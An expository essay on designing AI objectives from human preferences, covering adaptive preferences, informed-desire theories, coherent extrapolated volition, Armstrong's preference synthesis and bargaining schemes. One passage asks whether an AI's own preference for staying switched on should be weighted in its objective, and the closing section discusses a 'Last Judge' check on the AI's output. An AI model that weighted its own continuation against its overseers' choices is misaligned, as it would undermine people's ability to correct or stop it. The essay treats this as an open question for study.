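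Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should believe or follow a different theory. This doesn't make the theory false. A person with insomnia may sleep better if she stops trying to sleep, but she still needs sleep. Similarly, if people hate being governed by preference utilitarianism, it may be right by that theory's standard to stop using it.

In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) distinguishes two ways a theory can work against its own aims. A theory is directly self-defeating if people can follow it successfully and still achieve those aims less well than they could have. For example, two prisoners who each do what is best for themselves may betray each other and get seven years each, when they would have got one year each if both had stayed silent. A theory is indirectly self-defeating if *trying* to follow it makes things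 worse by its own standard, as when someone who thinks only of his own happiness ends up without friends. Fullhart argues that direct self-defeat alone is no reason to reject a theory, because the theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism.

The public that hates being governed by adding up preferences is a case of indirect self-defeat, because it objects to the AI's attempt to maximise preference satisfaction. Fullhart notes that indirect self-defeat can arise simply because people lack information. Better information would not help here, because the public would object just as much to Hare's archangel, which has superhuman knowledge.

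Whether the theory is false depends on people's reasons for rejecting it. Some may just dislike the idea, while others may think the promise to the residents matters more than any total. If the second group is right, the theory is false, even if only one person has noticed. The AI treats both groups the same way, counting the people in each and measuring how strongly they feel.

Self-effacement matters more for an AI than for a moral theory, which can be true even if nobody follows it. Once an AI has replaced its objective with majority rule, it no longer checks whether people still prefer majority rule to summing preferences. If opinion changes by 2060, people will have to change the system themselves, and a majority that benefits from majority rule may refuse. An AI that kept the power to switch back could correct this mistake, but it would not have given people the majority rule they asked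 for.

### Rules that choose themselves

In related work, economists have asked whether a voting rule would choose itself if a society used it to choose among rules. *Self-selective social choice functions* describes a rule that fails this test as rejecting itself by its own rationale. Voters in this setting care only about results, so each prefers whichever rule picks the option they like best.

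Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, considered rules that treat all options alike and pick an option whenever everyone ranks it first. He proved that such a rule chooses itself from every set of rivals only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking decides everything. This test is very demanding, and *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) points out that most societies compare their current rule with one alternative at a time. It asks whether Koray's result still holds in that case.

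Koray's theorem covers rules that use only people's rankings, so it does not apply to the weighted sum. If people care only about results, the weighted sum always selects itself, because a rule is then worth only as much as the road it picks, and no other rule can pick a road with a higher total (though one may tie). Majority voting can also select itself. In the road example, 1,000 commuters prefer the rule that gives them the valley route, so majority voting wins a vote between the two rules. Because each rule selects itself, these results don't help someone who has not yet picked a rule decide which is better.

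The result also depends on people caring only about outcomes, not about how decisions are made. If each of the 1,100 people adds 0.5 units for deciding by vote, voting scores higher than the weighted sum by the weighted sum's own count.

People may also care how the AI finds out what they want. Some will want a long interview, and others will want a short questionnaire so that the AI leaves them alone. The AI has to use some method to find out which one most people prefer. If interviews show a majority for interviews and questionnaires show a majority for questionnaires, the results will support whichever method the AI used. If each shows a majority for the other, the results will count against the method it used, and the AI is in the same position as it was with the man in the bar.

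Even small rules about recording answers affect whose preferences get counted. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted people's requests about AI, their instructions used the same code for a value someone had not mentioned and a value they were unsure about. A sensible AI would try several methods and rely most on the conclusions they have in common. But someone would still have to choose the methods, and the people who dislike all of them are the least likely to take part.

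### Counting only what people want for themselves

The usual fix is to count only self-regarding preferences, those about a person's own life, or only the preferences people had before they thought about morality. Ronald Dworkin argued for excluding other-regarding preferences so that one person's views about another would not affect what the other gets.

The repair works well for the simplest cases. Carl's original scores of 3 and 6 count once and are never revised, so A wins by 13 to 11. The couple on the valley street count for no more than two strangers. The husband and wife don't buy the car, which also gives them what they want for each other.

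But it requires the AI to know which preferences are moral. Another person might have had Carl's revised scores of 6.5 and 5.5 all along, so the AI could tell that his are moral only from his history. Carl also no longer holds his original scores, so the AI would be satisfying preferences that nobody has. People who were brought up to care about fairness may never have had preferences that predate their moral views.

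The repair also leaves some loops in place. The man's wish to be badly off concerns only his own life, so it is entirely self-regarding. Excluding it would require a further rule against preferences about how well one's preferences are satisfied, which would also exclude a healthier person's wish to be well off.

In other cases the repair excludes too much. The preference of the woman two hundred miles away who wants the hill left wild would no longer count. Parents' wishes for their children would count only where the children want the same. The argument about the car doesn't support either exclusion, because it applies only to people who want others to be well off by those others' own standards. The woman wants something for the hill, and a parent may want a child to learn the piano when the child would rather not.

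Wishes about procedure are harder to classify. A resident who says "I want a say in what happens on my street" seems to be talking about her own life, while one who says "everyone should have a say" does not. Yet they would vote the same way and might be equally upset if there were no vote. If the AI excludes the second wish, it can keep governing by summed preferences even when almost everyone wants it to stop. The public prefers that such wishes count, so ignoring them has to be justified by some standard other than preferences.

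A narrower repair would limit only how strongly people's utilities can depend on each other, so that the calculation always has a sensible answer. The woman's wish about the hill would then count. But the limit would understate how much some people love each other, and the couple would still count for more than the strangers.

### Whether the AI counts itself

An AI with this objective also prefers some outcomes to others, so it may seem to be an affected party. Let S be the total for everyone else. The AI wants the overall total W to be as high as possible, so if its preference has weight *c*, then

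W = S + cW

and W = S/(1 − c). With *c* at 0.5, every option's total doubles and the ranking stays the same, so counting the AI changes nothing. With *c* at 1, the equation has no solution unless S is zero, in which case every value of W is a solution. With *c* at 2, W equals −S, and an AI that trusted the algebra would choose the worst option for everyone else. Ten copies of the AI with a weight of 0.2 each would have the same effect.

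Leaving out the AI's wish to maximise the total is therefore sensible, since counting it is either pointless or disastrous. This doesn't settle whether to count other preferences an AI might have, such as a preference for staying switched on. The definition of an affected party doesn't exclude machines, and Oesterheld's formula would give these preferences weight. Designers who exclude them are deciding whose preferences matter before the AI has counted any. But if these preferences count, a contractor who wants the valley route could increase its weight in the total by training a million assistants to want it too.

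## People who have adapted to deprivation

People's preferences also change without an AI's influence. People who have had little for a long time may come to want little, and an AI that gives them what they want will leave them with little. This problem is the best-known external critique of preference satisfaction. The critics accept that such people get what they want but deny that this makes them well off.

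### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster took the fox as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) for what he called adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he cannot have them, but a utilitarian who consults his preferences will conclude that keeping him away from them does him no harm. In an earlier essay, in Sen and Williams's collection, Elster treated this as a problem for every variety of utilitarianism, whether it uses totals or averages, and whether it uses strengths of preference or only rankings.

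The fox finds it painful to want something out of reach, and the wanting goes away without his deciding or noticing. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less, by contrast, has chosen to do so. For Elster, the fault lies in the unconscious process. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that his account makes no reference to an objective notion of well-being, so he doesn't have to claim that grapes are good for foxes. Elster also considered the extreme case in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Any policy would then satisfy them, and the weighted sum would be the same for every road.

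Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two lines of criticism. Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum begin with capabilities, the things people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame.

### The widows of Singur

Some observers of rural India reported that a typical village woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing her family's. They concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply to her. Sen (1987) argued instead, in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, that a woman who does not separate her own interests from her family's helps to sustain an arrangement in which she gets less food and medical care than the men. People with few prospects also learn to want less,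 because this saves them from disappointment. Measures of happiness or fulfilled desires then hardly reflect their deprivation, which Sen considered an embarrassment for utilitarianism.

Sen's most famous evidence comes from Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, where the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen reported that nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 per cent of the widows, none of whom called their health "indifferent". Widows were among the worst-treated people in rural India, so Sen did not believe they were that much healthier than the widowers.

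The contrast is stronger evidence about how people describe themselves than about what they prefer. A widow may have kept her illness from an official, or had a stricter idea of what counts as ill, so the percentages alone do not show how far her answer was from the truth. Even if she sincerely thought she was well, she may have wanted good health as much as any widower did. In that case, her illness frustrated that wish whether or not she knew about it, and an AI that took her answer at face value would have misjudged what she wanted. A preference utilitarian can make this criticism without appealing to any standard other than preference satisfaction.

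Sen had better evidence of the deprivation itself, because population counts do not depend on how people describe their lives. In 1987 he noted that Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while less developed countries taken together had 97. If India had had Africa's ratio of women to men, it would have had about 30 million more women.

It is harder to know how many women accepted their position, but acceptance seems to depend on circumstances. Sen cites a study by Zarina Bhatty of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most said their families treated them better because they earned money, and many thought women should have their own income. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur who worked at home. Their lace sold on the world market, but they did not regard making it as real work and so could not bargain for a fair wage. The two groups differed in other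 ways too, but the comparison fits Sen's view that outside earnings can change what women claim for themselves.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, proposes a list of central capabilities that every government should secure for everyone, and openly accepts that the list conflicts with some people's preferences. It includes things that men have often preferred to deny women and, more awkwardly, things that many women have not wanted for themselves.

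### Where the road goes

Suppose the 100 residents in the road example, who stood to lose 12 units each, are instead from poor families that have lived beside a quarry for thirty years. They no longer expect quiet and have largely stopped wanting it, so each would lose only 3 units if the road were built. The commuters still gain 1,000 units in total, so the valley route is now better by 700 units instead of worse by 200.

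The AI's estimate is exact. The residents' preferences really are that weak, and Hare's archangel would choose the same route. The decision may also lead to another like it, because after ten years beside a main road, the residents may mind a waste incinerator less than anyone else in the region would.

Counting preferences at face value is sometimes right. If the residents had moved there because they liked a busy street, the same 3 units would be a good reason to build the road beside them. But the weighted sum contains only the number, which is the same whether the residents like busy streets or have got used to thirty years of quarry dust.

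### Reasonable adaptation

La Fontaine ended his version of the fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Many people do adapt sensibly. A man who is too short for professional basketball and comes to love coaching has not deceived himself, and it would be absurd to discount that love because he once wanted something else. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. The coach presumably would, while the fox might drop his preference once he saw where it came from.

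This works well for the coach and the fox, but less well for a woman brought up to believe that she should eat last. She may approve of her preference for eating last when she reflects on it, because her upbringing also shaped the standards she uses to judge it.

Two other philosophers question what critics infer from the usual examples. In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), H. E. Baber discusses Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker in India whom Nussbaum had described. Jayamma carried bricks for less money than the men earned, and did not protest. Baber argues that this does not show she preferred low pay. She might have lost her job if she had protested, and she would surely have taken equal pay if anyone had offered it. Someone who picks the best of several bad options reveals only how she ranks those options. On this account, a preference utilitarian can say that Jayamma is badly off because she cannot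 get something she would much rather have.

If an estimator only watches people choose among the options they have, it never observes the wishes that would reveal their deprivation. The quarry families may have said "3" because they thought 12 was not worth asking for, in which case the AI has misread them after all. Baber's explanation works unless a person has actually lost the wish for something better.

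Serene Khader objects to treating deprived women as though they could not think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she points out that women often accept a bad arrangement as part of a bargain. A mother who gives her sons the best food may have worked out that she will depend on them when she is old. Rich people's preferences also adapt to circumstances, and few people propose overruling them for that reason. So a critic needs a reason for concern other than adaptation itself, and that reason must not insult the person.

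Khader argues that a person's preference deserves scrutiny if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if she would probably change it in better ones. Khader thinks outsiders should then talk to her about it without assuming they know her reasons. This criticism is more respectful than the charge of irrationality, but because its standard is flourishing, it helps the critics of preference satisfaction more than its defenders.

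### What an informed person would want

Harsanyi would reply by counting informed preferences, as he did for the man with pneumonia who asked for the wrong medicine. Other philosophers worked out what "informed" might require. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the person as she actually is. The difference matters because a fully informed woman would have no use for reading lessons herself, but would want her illiterate self to have them.

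Giving people information works well when their adaptation depends on a false belief. The fox in the fable would stop calling the grapes sour if he tasted them. A resident who has never slept in a quiet room might raise her 3 to 12 after a month in one. But a woman can know every medical fact about hunger and still think her sons should eat first.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what entitles anyone to make such corrections. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes his comparison with a watch. A person who wants to know the time has reason to charge the watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Enoch thinks the same applies to the view that something is good for a person because she wants it. On that view, her wants cannot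 be inaccurate, and those who improve them anyway seem to be aiming at an answer that they accept on other grounds.

They could count her actual wants instead of improved ones, but that gives implausible results. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know they are incompatible.

Sobel answers that the correction aims at ordinary facts about what each option would be like. A careful test of which ice cream a person likes best involves cleansing her palate between flavours and varying their order, and these precautions do not presuppose that one flavour is the right one to like. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry has a false picture of the marriage, so in a sense she does not want *that* marriage. Sobel also denies that only actual wants have a real connection to the person. A parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it"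 appeals to the child's own tastes.

Enoch had already conceded that his objection does not damage theorists who propose revising the ordinary idea of value instead of analysing it, and Sobel notes that many prominent idealisers do this. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* replies to Sobel. Dorsey takes a third position, that the central idea of such theories does require idealised attitudes, but not the kind most of their supporters have in mind.

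Sobel's defence seems sound, but it justifies only corrections that give people an accurate picture of their options. If a mother has such a picture and still wants to eat last, she wants what she would actually get, and Sobel's reasoning gives no ground for discounting her preference. A theorist could add that a preference counts only if the person formed it with decent options available. That would exclude the mother's preference, but somebody would have to decide which options are decent, and Enoch's suspicion would then be justified.

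### A judge of every life

A fully informed person may also be impossible. In earlier work, Sobel argued that nobody could have an accurate picture of all the lives open to her. For example, a person might have many different first kisses, depending on the life she leads. After experiencing several of them, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. She could forget each life before trying the next and then remember them all at the end, but a person who remembers a thousand lives is still a strange judge of what a first kiss means to someone with no such memories.

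Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Appreciating a life takes a certain character, and the character that lets someone appreciate a life of solitude may prevent her from appreciating a life of politics. Someone who could appreciate every life might be so unlike the actual woman that the woman would have no reason to accept that person's judgment.

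A defender can answer by requiring less knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, required perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. One might also compare lives two at a time, informing the person only about those two. Then no single person would have to judge everything, and the comparison would often be enough for a practical decision, such as whether a month of quiet nights is better than a month of noise.

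But a different informed self then judges each pair, and their verdicts may not fit together. One prefers a village to a city, another prefers the city to a suburb, and a third prefers the suburb to the village. A utility function would need

U(village) > U(city) > U(suburb) > U(village)

which is impossible, so the weighted sum would have nothing to add up. In 2009 Sobel still considered informed desire the most plausible account of well-being available, and left these objections for another occasion.

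### Preferences as evidence

All these theories assume that welfare consists in satisfying the right preferences, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* still supports that assumption. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject it because people's preferences are not always about their own interests, and even when they are, false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

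On this view, preferences still matter, but as evidence. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason for policy to respond to preferences is that in some circumstances they are a good guide to what will benefit people. In other circumstances, there is little reason to satisfy them. An AI that talked people into wanting less would be like a doctor who tried to cure a fever by cooling the thermometer, because it would change the evidence without making anybody better off.

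An invented example shows how the AI's reasoning would change. It is considering a village clinic and thinks that any given villager has a 0.8 chance of benefiting from one. Among people with ordinary prospects, 90 per cent of those who would benefit ask for a clinic, as do 20 per cent of those who would not. If a villager with such prospects does not ask, the probability that she would benefit falls to

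(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

But if long deprivation means that only 30 per cent of those who would benefit ask, the same silence gives

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78

The AI can account for adaptation without calling anyone irrational. It only has to treat silence as weaker evidence of what people want when they have learned not to ask, so their silence hardly changes its estimate of their preferences.

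The evidential view also removes the circularity of letting a procedure define the preferences it measures. On this view, the AI estimates people's welfare, and its estimate can be wrong even if the AI has recorded every preference perfectly.

The designers now have to specify that something else. The AI cannot learn the figure of 30 per cent by asking people whether they want a clinic. Somebody has to find out independently who would benefit, and that depends on what counts as a benefit. If welfare is freedom from disease, doctors can examine the villagers, and a contented woman's silence may be poor evidence of her welfare, though it may be very good evidence if welfare is contentment. Hausman hoped that preferences could serve as evidence whichever theory of welfare one accepts. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* examines whether this lets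 policy-makers avoid choosing a theory. Hausman's approach seems unlikely to help them here, since the theories disagree about the people whose wants have adapted.

Nussbaum's list is one possible specification. She tries to limit the paternalism by making capability the goal, so a government provides a clinic but nobody has to attend. She admits that her idea of choice is normative and does not reflect how many people actually reason. Leaving people free to stay away does not help much when money is short, because a village that gets a clinic it did not ask for may go without the temple it wanted.

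When a villager protests, the AI gets new evidence, but its designers have already decided how it will interpret that evidence. If their list includes health but not worship, the AI may conclude from her protest that she underrates medicine. But she may know exactly what the clinic would do for her and still think a life without a temple is worse than one without a clinic.

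## Coherent extrapolated volition: estimating what people would want

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton asked what one person would want if better informed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should predict this for all of humanity and act on the wishes people would turn out to share. He distrusted giving the AI a list of moral principles instead, because the people who drew up such lists never seemed to ask what would happen if the list was wrong.

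His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the killing out of his volition.

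The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Yudkowsky included the last condition because people change one another's minds, and he did not want to know what each person would decide alone.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three of the ways such a prediction can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the prediction to Fred as he is now. He would agree about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at long distance he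 could not understand it at all.

The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI should also be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought the AI should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not fill their lives with them.

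This objective is more cautious than the weighted sum. If the residents of the valley street and the commuters still disagreed about the road after that learning and discussion, an AI maximising the sum would pick a side anyway, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would leave the decision to them. If people's extrapolated wishes did not cohere at all, humanity would not want anything in this sense, and the AI should shut down safely.

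Yudkowsky expected more agreement than that. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and he thought that goodwill tends to accumulate across people in a way that hatred does not. If two groups each want to harm the other, neither wish wins general support, but someone who wishes both groups well adds support to what each wants for itself. This is a hopeful guess about human psychology, and he offered no evidence that there would be enough goodwill to produce the agreement he expected.

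Later in the same essay he removed the coherence rules from the starting design. A rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to repeal if repealing it also requires compromise, so he preferred to let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide whether to have one.

### The first method

To get from Fred's brain to his volition, the AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky called a "dynamic". A procedure doesn't extrapolate Fred's volition just because a programmer calls it "extrapolation". Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and reads an answer in the waving leaves. Fred would object to this method, but an AI that used it to find out whether he objects would only look at the leaves again.

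This is the regress in the proposal. The programmers would like people's extrapolated wishes to choose the method of extrapolation, but they need a method to read those wishes. If they use a second method to choose the first, they need a third to choose the second. Yudkowsky accepted that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". His programmers write a satisfactory first method themselves, then use it to ask which method people would want instead. If E₀ is the programmers' method, the AI calculates

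E₁ = E₀(which method?), E₂ = E₁(which method?), …

and stops when a method returns itself.

An invented example shows what this can and can't correct. Suppose the only thing to settle is how many years of further reflection the AI should simulate. After less than ten years of reflection, people would choose five, and after more than ten they would choose fifty. Programmers who start with two years will end up with five, and those who start with twenty will end up with fifty. Both results are stable because the people consulted at each one would approve of it. If people instead chose fifty after five years and five after fifty, the process would never stop.

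Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting points might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own criterion. He was content with this as long as people ended up somewhere pleasant to live. But a place that is pleasant by one criterion may be unpleasant by another. He also suggested that the AI could compare the possible results by predicting what humane philosophers would think of them, though it would need a method to predict that too.

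Repeating the process is still worthwhile, because a rough first method may be good enough to reveal its own faults. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) mentions that women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. The electorate corrected its own membership, but women had to wait until enough men agreed.

### Whose wishes, and how to read them

Baum takes this case to show why designers cannot leave such questions to the AI. Before it consults anybody, they must decide who has standing (whose views count), how to measure those views, and how to combine them into one.

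Yudkowsky proposed that the AI extrapolate the wishes of all humans now alive, and left it to them to decide whether to include chimpanzees. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that the initial group should include every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences. If the AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the head of the company that built it, everyone else would depend on how much the included people cared about them. Animals are in that position under Yudkowsky's proposal, and Moret thinks factory farming is a bad sign of how humans would treat them. Digital minds might be even worse off, since an AI could easily copy them and might not notice that they were suffering.

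Beings that don't exist yet are a problem for this proposal. If the AI counted everyone who would exist after its next action, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, much as Wei Dai's AI could fill the valley with people who love traffic. Moret proposes that the AI count only those who exist at the time of each decision. They would know that any new minds would get a say, and could decline to create them. This works if the existing group doesn't want such minds. It would not help against a contractor who was already running a million AI assistants when the counting began, if those assistants were sentient.

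According to Moret, Yudkowsky later gave two reasons for starting with humans. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be so unlike ours that the results would be unwelcome, and programmers who included animals would be siding with the people who care most about them. Moret answers that leaving animals out is not neutral either, and that predators' wishes would count for little against their victims' wish not to suffer.

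The second answer is convincing about suffering, but it is less clear what else a squirrel would want if it knew more. The AI can start from a person's opinions about how she would like to improve, but a squirrel presumably has none. The programmers would have to decide what a wiser squirrel is like, and the answer would mostly reflect their decision. Yudkowsky similarly worried that an AI extrapolating from a six-month-old's mind alone might produce something very strange, because nothing in that mind aims at becoming a human adult. Moret also concedes that trying to include everyone could backfire, for example if the AI created huge numbers of digital minds and then misread their suffering.

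Even one adult's preferences are difficult to measure. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her driving, but save fuel if it learned from her answers to a questionnaire. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the researchers used different procedures. At −6 per cent, 100 units of harm from the valley road in fifty years' time would count as about 2,200 units today, while at an infinite rate they would count as nothing.

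Extrapolation might reconcile an environmentalist's driving with her opinions, but the designers must choose how she reflects, including whether she does so alone or with others. Yudkowsky preferred discussion because he hoped being around others would make people nicer. Baum points out that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that philosophers did much of their best moral thinking alone.

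When the AI combines the results, some will include values that people refuse to trade for anything else. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever stop people from driving as they like. An AI that recorded both values as infinitely strong would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. The designers could cap the strength of each value, but that would misrepresent both people's views. Baum concludes that consulting society at most reduces how far designers impose their own views, and that the choices designers still have to make may matter more than the decision to consult.

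### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, and Armstrong tried to write down the assumptions an AI would need to infer them. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes an approach in which people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis, and the AI does most of the inference about what a person wants.

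The AI starts from judgements that people make in their own heads, such as that one outcome is better than another or that something they did was a mistake. It counts only judgements made in reasonable situations, because drugs or brain surgery could make people endorse almost anything. Armstrong also excludes the judgements of the greatly improved versions of people that Yudkowsky's AI would consult, unless a person wants to be guided by such a version of herself. The AI then weights each preference by its intensity and adjusts the weights to fit the person's preferences about her own preferences. For example, if she wishes she cared less about money, the AI gives her desire for money less weight.

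The preferences that remain will still conflict. Armstrong would add up some of them and combine others with a "smooth minimum", which depends mainly on whichever preference does worst. For two preferences with scores x and y, one version is

−ln(e^(−x) + e^(−y))

Suppose a woman wants to avoid being hurt and also wants close friends. A solitary life scores 10 for the first wish and 0 for the second, while a sociable life scores 4 and 5. Adding the scores favours the solitary life, 10 to 9, but the smooth minimum favours the sociable one, about 3.7 to 0. Both rules use the same facts about her. Armstrong lets a person's own views change how the AI combines their preferences, but he admits that his starting rules, and how strongly a person must feel before the rules change, are somewhat arbitrary.

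Armstrong had used a similar case to argue that the method would be safe. An AI might abolish close human relationships because they are sometimes painful, but people can see that hardly anyone would endorse this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. In the comments on his agenda, a reader objected that the designers fix the method of synthesis separately, and the AI merely maximises the result. The AI's intelligence is therefore no evidence that the method is good. If the rule is to add, a more intelligent AI will be more certain that the totals are 10 and 9, but it will still choose the solitary life.

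Armstrong replied that he was assuming the ideal method is sound and claiming only that an AI approximating it would avoid obvious disasters. The clarification is fair, but somebody still has to show that the method is sound before the AI starts work.

If the AI relies on people's views about their own preferences, it may also make permanent a view nobody has examined. Suppose a resident of the valley street believes that she should never revise what her parents taught her. The AI would respect this and protect her other values from argument. If she would have changed her mind after a few years of thought, or if there are moral truths she has missed, she will never find out. Other people try to work out what to value by doing philosophy. To respect that, the AI would have to tell good philosophy from bad, and nobody knows how to teach it to do that.

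Armstrong responded by giving less weight to views that are both ignorant and confident. But the resident does not think her view is ignorant, so the designers would need some other basis for giving it less weight. Armstrong also said he would defer to a moral theory if somebody produced compelling reasons for it, though he thought this unlikely. He said he was aiming for an adequate result because he doubted that a best one exists.

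Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar difficulty. His AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it asks what Fred's volition is. If today's Fred answers, his prejudices determine what the wiser Fred has to work with, but the AI can't consult a wiser Fred without having already extrapolated him. Yudkowsky's solution is to start with changes that don't presuppose wisdom. The AI can ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more facts, extrapolate a Fred who is wiser by that definition, and ask again. This avoids the circularity, but Fred's present views and the programmers' idea of "knowing more" still set the direction of the extrapolation.

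### Bargaining with people who want others harmed

Armstrong's method produces a utility function for one person. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers taking a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and warns that many preferences are about how other people live, including which religious or cultural beliefs they hold.

A later version of coherent extrapolated volition settles such conflicts by bargaining. Each person has a delegate who knows what that person would want after extrapolation. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do. While they negotiate, they must act as if the winner will be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This is meant to protect minorities, since under simple majority rule 51 per cent could do whatever they liked to the rest.

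A critic of this version pointed out that it also gives leverage to people who want others harmed. Suppose one person in every hundred is a fanatic who thinks that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. For each heretic that punishment is worth −100,000, and being left alone is worth 0. If the delegates reach no agreement, the fanatics vote for the punishment, and the heretics' delegates must value this prospect at

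0.01 × (−100,000) = −1,000

They will therefore vote for any lesser punishment that harms each heretic by less than 1,000, if they must to win over the fanatics. Everyone then votes for it and the AI carries it out, although the fanatics would have lost an ordinary vote by 99 to 1.

The fanatics have more leverage the more harm they want to do. If they wanted something ten times worse, the heretics would accept up to 10,000 units of harm to avoid it. Someone who would take a bribe instead also gains by wanting to do more harm, because the others will give him more resources to drop the demand.

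One reply is that human utilities have limits, so the lesser and greater punishments might be almost equally bad, in which case the threat would achieve little. That would weaken the extreme case. But a very capable AI could probably devise something much worse than anything the heretics could imagine, and an ordinary threat would be enough for the man who wants a bribe.

The critic proposed a rule to remove the leverage. The AI would count a preference about a person only if it showed concern for her well-being, or if she would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish a heretic would then not be counted, and their delegates would have nothing to threaten her with. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude malicious preferences, but he decided in advance which kinds were malicious. This rule instead gives the person concerned some control over which preferences about her count.

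The rule depends on two phrases that the designers would have to define. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishing a heretic will save her soul, and would describe his wish to punish her as concern for her well-being. It is also unclear which preferences are "about" someone. A commuter who wants the valley road has a preference about a road, but the residents may reasonably say that the preference is about them.

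The critic accepted that an AI with this rule would no longer simply be doing what humanity wants, since a group could not overrule an individual on such matters. Yudkowsky resisted building in such protections. He called it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, but he thought that programmers who ruled this out in advance would be taking over the world by imposing their own moral views. He also argued for starting with a collective procedure because it can later hand power to individuals, whereas a procedure that starts with individual control can never change back. However, the fanatics' victims might not survive long enough to benefit from a later transfer of power to individuals.

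### Who could check the answer?

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. The judge cannot edit the outcome, because that would put one person in charge of everyone's future. If the answer is no, the programmers may try a different method, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts, so that they couldn't keep trying methods until one suited them. The limit also guards against the judge's mistakes. If every outcome were bad and the judge wrongly approved one in ten, the chance of a bad outcome getting through would be 27 per cent in three attempts and 81 per cent in sixteen.

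The standard the judge should use is harder to specify. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake. A judge who relies on present values may therefore veto real moral progress. If she instead asks what a wiser version of herself would think, she has to predict that version's views, and if she uses the AI's method to do so, she is no longer an independent check.

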